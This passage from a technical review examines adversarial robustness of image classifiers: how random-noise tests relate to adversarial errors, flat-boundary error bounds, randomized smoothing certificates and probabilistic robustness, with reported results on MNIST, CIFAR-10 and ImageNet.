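| Pepper noise, 20% of pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random small shifts of the pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The network appears to have learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, which works because most pixels in MNIST are almost black or almost white. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. An attacker who can raise a black pixel by at most 0.3 cannot get it past the threshold, so thresholding removes the change. Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.3 raises about 5% of black pixels past 0.5, and the threshold then turns them fully white. A threshold is highly nonlinear, so there is no reason to expect the flat-boundary formula to hold.

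### Are adversarial errors ordinary errors?

Gilmer goes further and argues that the distance to the nearest error is not a useful measure of robustness, because any classifier that makes errors must have a nearest one. He thinks researchers should instead study how classifiers cope with changed conditions. This is persuasive if the aim is a classifier that works in bad weather or with a poor camera, but less so if an attacker has to keep a change small to avoid notice, because the nearest error is then the one that matters. Ford and colleagues answer that a classifier that makes errors in random noise is already insecure, since an attacker who need not keep the change small can use noise.

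In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found that adversarial errors differ from a classifier's mistakes on clean pictures. They designed a visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes, and trained networks on practically unlimited data. The networks' mistakes on new clean pictures were mostly near the true boundary, where people would also find the task difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes.

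This is consistent with the argument about noise, which concerns mistakes on noisy pictures rather than clean ones. When Kindermans and Staats allowed only adversarial examples that were valid pictures for the task, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and the errors that remained were mostly near the true boundary. If adversarial errors were unrelated to errors in noise, noise training should have had little effect on them. But the task was artificial, and in the experiments described here, noise training on photographs has never removed adversarial errors as thoroughly.

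### Noise as a check on defences

Some published defences against adversarial attacks only make errors harder to find. Attacks such as projected gradient descent follow the slope of the network's loss. If a defence rounds pixel values to a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the slope gives the attack no direction to follow. Attacks designed to work around the rounding can still find the errors.

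Random noise doesn't use the slope, so hiding the slope offers no protection against it. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. These included rounding, JPEG compression, moving pixels around, removing noise with another network, and randomly resizing and padding the picture. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas training on noise did. If the designers of these defences had run the same test, they could have taken the lack of improvement as a warning that the errors had not moved. In the published version's abstract, Ford and colleagues recommend errors in noise as a measure that is practical to compute.

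A poor result in this test suggests that a network is vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations, but does not prove it. The adversarially trained MNIST network would have failed the test, although it did resist small perturbations. A good result is even weaker evidence of robustness, since the noise-trained networks in *PRBench* kept most of their labels in moderate noise but almost none under a strong attack.

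## Using random noise to test or guarantee adversarial robustness

Counting a classifier's errors on noisy images is a simple test, but a classifier can pass it and still be easy to attack, because random noise a few times as large as an adversarial perturbation rarely causes an error. Noise is more useful as part of the classifier. Classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most common label gives a result that provably can't change under small adversarial perturbations, although this method is less accurate than an ordinary classifier.

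### Noise around originals and their adversarial versions

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, compared how stable classifiers' labels are around ordinary pictures and around adversarial ones. They used a linear classifier and a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, and OverFeat, a 2013 network, for ImageNet photographs. For each classifier, they made 125 pairs of an original picture and an adversarial version, which the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label. The ImageNet pairs came from only 25 photographs, each altered towards five wrong labels.

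They then added Gaussian noise to both pictures in each pair, 100 times at each noise level, and recorded the labels. The noise's variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the adversarial changes to the pixel values, so the strongest noise had about 5.7 times the standard deviation of those changes.

The original images mostly kept their labels even in the strongest noise, while the adversarial versions lost theirs sooner. Still, moving all the adversarial versions out of the wrong class took noise considerably stronger than the adversarial change. This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' proposal that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, because faint noise would move an image out of a tiny pocket.

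A nearly flat boundary would produce the stability seen in the originals. OverFeat's input has 146,523 values, whose square root is 383, so even the strongest noise would typically move a photograph towards the boundary by only 5.7/383 of the adversarial distance, or about 1/68. The noise was also weak in absolute terms. The adversarial changes to the photographs had an average standard deviation of 1.9 on the 0 to 255 scale, so the strongest noise had a standard deviation of about 0.04 on the 0 to 1 scale, half that of the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

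Other results fit a flat boundary less well. When Tabacof and Valle added noise with the same mean and variance as the adversarial change, nearly every ImageNet picture either kept its label in all 100 noisy copies or lost it in all 100. With a single flat boundary and noise that averages zero, a picture can't lose its label in more than about half the copies, because the noise pushes it away from the boundary as often as towards it. A picture could lose its label in every copy because the boundary is curved, because several rival classes are nearby or because the noise steadily shifts the network's features. The noise's mean could also be the cause, since a mean other than zero moves every copy the same way.

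Tabacof and Valle also tried noise that copied the distribution of the adversarial changes, which has more extreme values than a normal distribution with the same variance. This noise changed more ImageNet labels than Gaussian noise did, but made little difference on MNIST. If the decision boundary is flat, the choice of distribution should hardly matter, because the movement towards the boundary is a sum of small contributions from thousands of pixels, and such sums are close to normally distributed whatever the distribution of each contribution.

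### Two thousand random perturbations per picture

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger test of the same kind in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023, revised 2024). They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as telling aeroplanes from cats, and trained a small convolutional network on each. They did the same with Fashion MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, and with photographs of German traffic signs. For ImageNet, they tested two ready-made networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 validation pictures covering all 1,000 classes.

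Their attack finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest from the clean picture, then tries 256 evenly spaced lengths from 0 to 5 in that direction. The shortest length that changes the label is the size of the attack. For each test picture on which the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that size. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so nearly every draw was about as long as the radius. The table gives the share of these pictures for which at least one of the 2,000 draws changed the label.

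| Radius, in multiples of the attack's size | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | almost none | almost none |
| 5 | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | almost none | almost none |
| 10 | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The attack fooled ResNet50 on 94% of the ImageNet pictures it had labelled correctly, and VGG19 on 97%. A tester using random perturbations ten times as long would have found a problem with only one picture in 40 for ResNet50 and one in 70 for VGG19.

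The 40.6% for CIFAR-10 is well above the median over all 45 problems, which is 29% when calculated from the full results. The 40.6% is the median of only nine problems, those that pair each class with the next one on the list, and their results range from 6.4% to 45.1%.

These percentages also count a picture as a failure after a single error, so they are far higher than the noise error rates. For one picture of a cat, the attack had a length of 1.94, and random perturbations ten times as long changed the label in 83 of 2,000 draws (4.2%). For a picture of an aeroplane, the attack had a length of 0.39, and random perturbations ten times as long changed the label in four of 2,000 draws (0.2%).

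### The bound for a flat boundary

Sutton and colleagues proved why random draws find so few errors when the boundary is flat. If the boundary is at a distance ε from the picture and the noise comes from a ball of radius δ, which is at least as large as ε, then:

chance of an error ≤ ½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

The expression in brackets is below 1 and its exponent grows with n, so the bound shrinks exponentially as n increases. If δ is ten times ε, the expression equals 0.99. The bound is then about 1% for 784 pixel values and about one in ten million for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

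This seems to contradict the formula that Ford and colleagues used, in which the noise error rate is 1 − Φ(ε/σ) and n plays no part. The two agree once the noise has the same size in both. Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√n, so the matching ball has a radius δ of σ√n. Putting this into the bound gives:

½ × (1 − ε²/(nσ²))^(n/2) ≈ ½ × exp(−ε²/(2σ²))

The dimension cancels out, leaving a well-known upper bound on 1 − Φ(ε/σ), so the bound follows the normal tail but is somewhat looser. At a distance of 2.33σ, for example, the exact error rate is 1% and the bound is 3.3%.

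The dispute over whether noise can expose adversarial weakness therefore depends largely on what the researcher holds constant as images get larger. The table shows both choices for a flat boundary at a distance of 0.5.

| Input dimension | σ if the noise length is always 5 | Error rate | Noise length if σ is always 0.2 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.18 | 0.26% | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| 3,072 | 0.09 | about 1 in 70 million | 11 | 0.6% |
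| 150,528 | 0.013 | less than 1 in 10³²⁸ | 78 | 0.6% |

Sutton and colleagues fix the length of the noise as a multiple of the attack's size, so the noise at each pixel gets fainter as n grows. Ford and colleagues fix σ, as someone testing a camera would, since a sensor with more pixels doesn't have less noise in each one. Sutton and colleagues warn that their result changes if the largest change to any pixel stays constant, because the Euclidean length then grows with √n.

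Sutton and colleagues also describe a model in which noise of fixed length continues to cause errors however many dimensions there are. The two classes fill the two halves of a ball with a radius of 1, and the boundary runs between the flat faces. In a high-dimensional half-ball, most points lie close to the flat face, typically at a distance of about 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. Noise of fixed length also moves a point towards the face by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so it pushes points across the boundary about as often in a million dimensions as in a thousand. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, the noise eventually becomes too weak to push points across it as n grows. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random tests miss adversarial errors because of the margin between typical pictures and the boundary.

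### More errors than a flat boundary allows

The measured errors are far more common than the bound permits. For CIFAR-10, with noise ten times the size of the attack, the bound on the chance of an error is about one in ten million per draw, so 2,000 draws should produce an error in at most 0.02% of pictures. Sutton and colleagues found errors in 41%. For ImageNet, the bound is below one picture in 10³²⁵, but they measured 2.5% and 1.4%. These bounds follow from their formula by simple arithmetic, though they don't calculate them. They present the experiments as confirming the theory, and noise did cause far fewer errors on the larger pictures, as predicted. But a flat boundary at the distance of the attack could not produce error rates this high.

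One explanation is that the attack didn't find the nearest error. It follows a direction computed once, at the clean picture, whereas projected gradient descent recalculates the direction after every step. If the nearest error to every CIFAR-10 picture were at 63% of the attack's length, a flat boundary would produce an error in about 41% of pictures, which matches the measured rate. For the cat, an error rate of 4.2% implies a flat boundary at a distance of 0.61, less than a third of the attack's length of 1.94. For the aeroplane, the same calculation gives a distance of 0.20, about half the attack's length of 0.39.

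There is good evidence that the attack was weak. Even at a length of 5, it failed on about 10% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and nearly half of the Fashion MNIST pictures in the typical two-class problem. In the bird and cat problem, random perturbations no longer than the attack changed the label of 0.26% of the pictures the attack could fool, so those pictures had errors at least as close in other directions. The tested lengths were also about 0.02 apart, so for a picture almost on the boundary, an error only 0.001 away would count as an attack of length 0.02.

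That last effect could explain the few errors on ImageNet, where some photographs may have two nearly tied labels. If the boundary were flat, an error rate of about one in 2,000 draws there would mean that the attack's length was about 12 times the true distance to the boundary. An overestimate that large is hard to believe for a typical photograph but easy to believe for one almost on the boundary.

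The curvature of the decision boundary is the other likely explanation. Perturbations ten times as long as the attack are strong noise for some pictures. For the cat, the perturbation had a length of 19.4, or a σ of about 0.35. A boundary that looks flat near the picture may bend towards it over such a distance, and noise this strong also shifts the network's internal features. Repeating the test with a multi-step attack would help separate the explanations. If the distances to the nearest errors fell by about a third on CIFAR-10, little would remain for curvature to explain.

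Sutton and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 networks on noisy pictures. With the strongest noise (σ of about 0.58), median test accuracy over the nine problems fell from 95.8% to 84.0%, while the share of pictures on which the attack could fool the networks rose from 90% to 97%. They conclude that noise training lowers accuracy a lot and does little for adversarial robustness. But they counted any error caused by a change of length 5 or less, so their main measure would not show the moderate increase in distance that Ford and colleagues found.

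In these experiments, the average attack was surprisingly shorter in all nine problems after training with the mildest noise, at a σ of about 0.06. For aeroplanes and cars, it fell from 1.25 to 0.69. Noise training may have brought the errors closer to the clean pictures, or it may have made the slope at the clean picture a better guide to the nearest error. In the second case, the attack had overestimated the distances in the ordinary networks. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

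### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing uses noise to build a classifier with guaranteed robustness, rather than to search for errors. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start with any classifier, which they call the base classifier. To label a picture, the method makes many copies with Gaussian noise of a fixed σ, runs the base classifier on each and returns the most common label. This whole procedure is the smoothed classifier.

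The share of copies that receive the winning label determines how far an attacker would have to move the picture to change the result. If that share is above one half, then:

guaranteed radius = σ × z(vote share)

As before, z is the normal quantile function. With a σ of 0.25 and a vote share of 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below 0.58 can change the smoothed classifier's label for that picture.

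The guarantee works because a small change to a picture can't change the votes much. The noisy copies of the original picture and of the slightly altered one come from overlapping clouds of points, so the base classifier sees many of the same pictures in both cases. Cohen and colleagues worked out that the original class would lose votes fastest if the base classifier had a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the change. With a σ of 0.25 and an initial share of 99%, even this classifier still gives the original class 91% of the votes after a change of size 0.25 and 63% after a change of 0.50. The share falls to 50% at 0.58.

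Ford and colleagues' estimate of the adversarial distance has the same form, with the noise error rate in place of the lost votes. Their formula applies to the base classifier and is accurate only if that classifier's boundary is roughly flat. For the smoothed classifier, a flat base boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guaranteed distance whatever the shape of the base classifier's boundary. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the votes alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a base classifier with a flat boundary would give the same votes and make an error just beyond that radius.

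With more than two classes, a fuller version of the formula also uses the share of the runner-up:

guaranteed radius = (σ/2) × (z(winner's share) − z(runner-up's share))

If the winning class has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, a σ of 0.25 gives a radius of 0.19. The simpler formula gives only 0.06, because it treats all the remaining votes as going to one other class.

### Labels, not confidence

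The vote counts only the base classifier's labels, so a fall in confidence under noise doesn't weaken the guarantee unless it produces wrong labels. Suppose noise lowers a two-class network's confidence from 99% to 60% in every copy but never changes the label. The vote is unanimous, and the picture gets the largest radius the method can give. A second network might be 95% confident in every copy but wrong in a fifth of them. Its 80% vote share gives a radius of only 0.21 at a σ of 0.25.

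The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. The base classifier could mislabel a point 0.01 from the clean picture, or even the clean picture itself, and still label 99% of the noisy copies correctly. A measured radius of 0.58 therefore gives no protection to someone who then runs the base classifier once on each picture without noise. Two-class linear classifiers are an exception. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing does not change the labels these classifiers assign, and that the guaranteed radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

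The guarantee doesn't mean that the label is right, either. If the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a dog picture "wolf", the smoothed classifier will label every image within the radius "wolf".

### How many copies the vote needs

Nobody can compute the exact vote share for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling and use a lower limit that is very likely to be correct. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per picture and accepts a one in 1,000 chance that the limits are wrong. If 9,900 of those copies have the same label at a σ of 0.25, the radius is about 0.55, instead of the 0.58 that an exact share of 99% would give. If all 10,000 agree, the lower limit is 99.93%, which gives a radius of 3.2σ, or 0.80.

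Sutton and colleagues object that methods such as this one need impractically many samples. According to their bound, the number needed to find a single error grows exponentially with the dimension when the noise has a fixed length. They infer that any reliable defence based on random noise must require an exponentially large amount of computation.

Smoothing avoids this objection because it only has to estimate how often the base classifier returns each label, not find an error. If 10,000 noisy copies produce no errors, they have revealed no adversarial example, but they still let the smoothed classifier be certified at the largest radius possible with that many copies. The number of copies needed depends on the radius as a multiple of σ and on the accepted risk, not on the number of pixels. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses 10,000 copies for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although the ImageNet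 pictures have at least about 50 times as many values.

Sampling takes a lot of computation when the radius is large compared with σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all given the same label. Researchers who want a larger radius usually increase σ instead.

For a given σ, the noise gets longer as the dimension increases. To guarantee a radius of 0.5 on a 224 by 224 colour picture with a σ of 0.25, the base classifier has to recognise pictures under noise with a length of 97, almost 200 times the radius. If the noise had to stay at a length of 5, σ would be 0.013, and 10,000 unanimous votes would guarantee a radius of just 0.04. So Sutton and colleagues are right that short noise is of little use in high dimensions, but long noise can be used without an exponential number of samples, though it lowers accuracy.

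Larger pictures can partly compensate for this. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution picture remains recognisable at a higher σ. Enlarging a picture from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels turns each original pixel into a block of 16. Averaging over each block cuts the noise to a quarter, so the object stays about as visible at four times the σ. The guaranteed radius can grow by the same factor.

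### The cost in accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as required. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, and the table adds the vote share that the simpler formula requires.

| Required radius | σ | Vote share needed | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
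|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 97.7% | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 97.7% | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 99.9% | 12% | 44% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, so the mildest of these settings lowers accuracy by about nine points before any attack. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowers it by another 23 points.

The radii are also small compared with the perturbations many attacks use. A perturbation with a length of 1.0 could change 100 pixel values by about 25 each on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by only 8 produces a perturbation with a length of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table.

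Recent versions often remove the noise before classifying. They pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures step by step, and give the cleaned copy to an ordinary classifier. This lets researchers use strong classifiers that were never trained on noisy pictures. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses one that labels 88.6% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly. For ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* combines a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a 305-million-parameter classifier, so processing 10,000 noisy copies of one photograph takes a great deal of computing.

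At high σ the diffusion model misestimates some of the noise, so the cleaned copies differ from the images the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle this difference. On MNIST, it reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% at a radius of 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best competing method, and describes this as the state of the art. Handwritten digits are far easier to classify than photographs, so this result does not show how well smoothing can work on ImageNet.

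Raising certified accuracy can lower ordinary accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* compared using one cleaned version of each noisy copy with taking a vote over five, and the vote increased certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean pictures. A majority vote makes the leading label win more often. If each version is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 99.1% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Easy pictures therefore gain a larger radius, while hard ones lose their correct label. The experiment used only 250 photographs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

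Raising σ allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy, because more pictures become unrecognisable. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* addresses this trade-off by using different σ values for different pictures. It reports strong results at both small and large radii, which it says no single σ can achieve. Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes that σ is the same for the original picture and any altered version, so a method that chooses σ for each picture must prevent an attacker from changing the choice.

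### Requiring only that errors be rare

Some researchers aim for less than a guarantee against every small perturbation. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the difference. A classifier is adversarially robust at a picture if no perturbation within a size limit changes its correct label. Its probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random perturbation within the same limit leaves the label correct. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) develops training methods for this weaker goal, and Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for it.

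Probabilistic robustness suits a camera or scanner, where nobody chooses the noise and a small error rate may be acceptable. But its value depends on the assumed noise distribution, and Wang and colleagues argue that testers rarely know the right one. They therefore train a network to produce the noise that causes the most errors. The network draws small patterns from a mixture of normal distributions and enlarges them smoothly to the picture's size, so neighbouring pixels change together.

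The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, counting only pictures that the network labelled correctly without noise. The learned noise in the table is the most harmful of the four versions they tried, and it can depend on the picture's true class.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Labels kept, uniform noise | Labels kept, learned noise | Labels kept, projected gradient descent |
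|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 95.6% | 34.9% |
| 8/255 | 99.3% | 86.5% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 97.3% | 64.9% | 0.05% |

At the largest limit, the network labeled no pictures correctly under a standard set of stronger attacks. A tester who used only uniform noise would still have scored it at 97%.

The learned noise probably isn't the worst possible noise. Wang and colleagues prove that if the noise could follow any distribution, including one that always gives the same perturbation, robustness to the worst noise would equal adversarial robustness. Their search also didn't find the worst noise within the family of distributions they allowed. Noise that can depend on both the picture and its class should cause at least as many errors as noise that can depend only on the class, because it can do everything the simpler noise can. But at the largest limit it left 76% of the labels correct, compared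 with 65% for the simpler noise. The learned noise thus gives an upper estimate of a network's robustness to unknown noise, just as an attack gives an upper estimate of the adversarial distance.

An average over pictures can also hide how well a network resists an attacker who has no skill but can try repeatedly. In uniform noise at the largest limit, 2.7% of the noisy copies received a wrong label. If every picture failed in 2.7% of its copies, someone who submitted 100 noisy copies of one picture would cause at least one error about 94% of the time. If 2.7% of the pictures failed in every copy and the others never did, that person would succeed on only 2.7% of pictures. The probabilistic robustness would be 97.3% in both cases.
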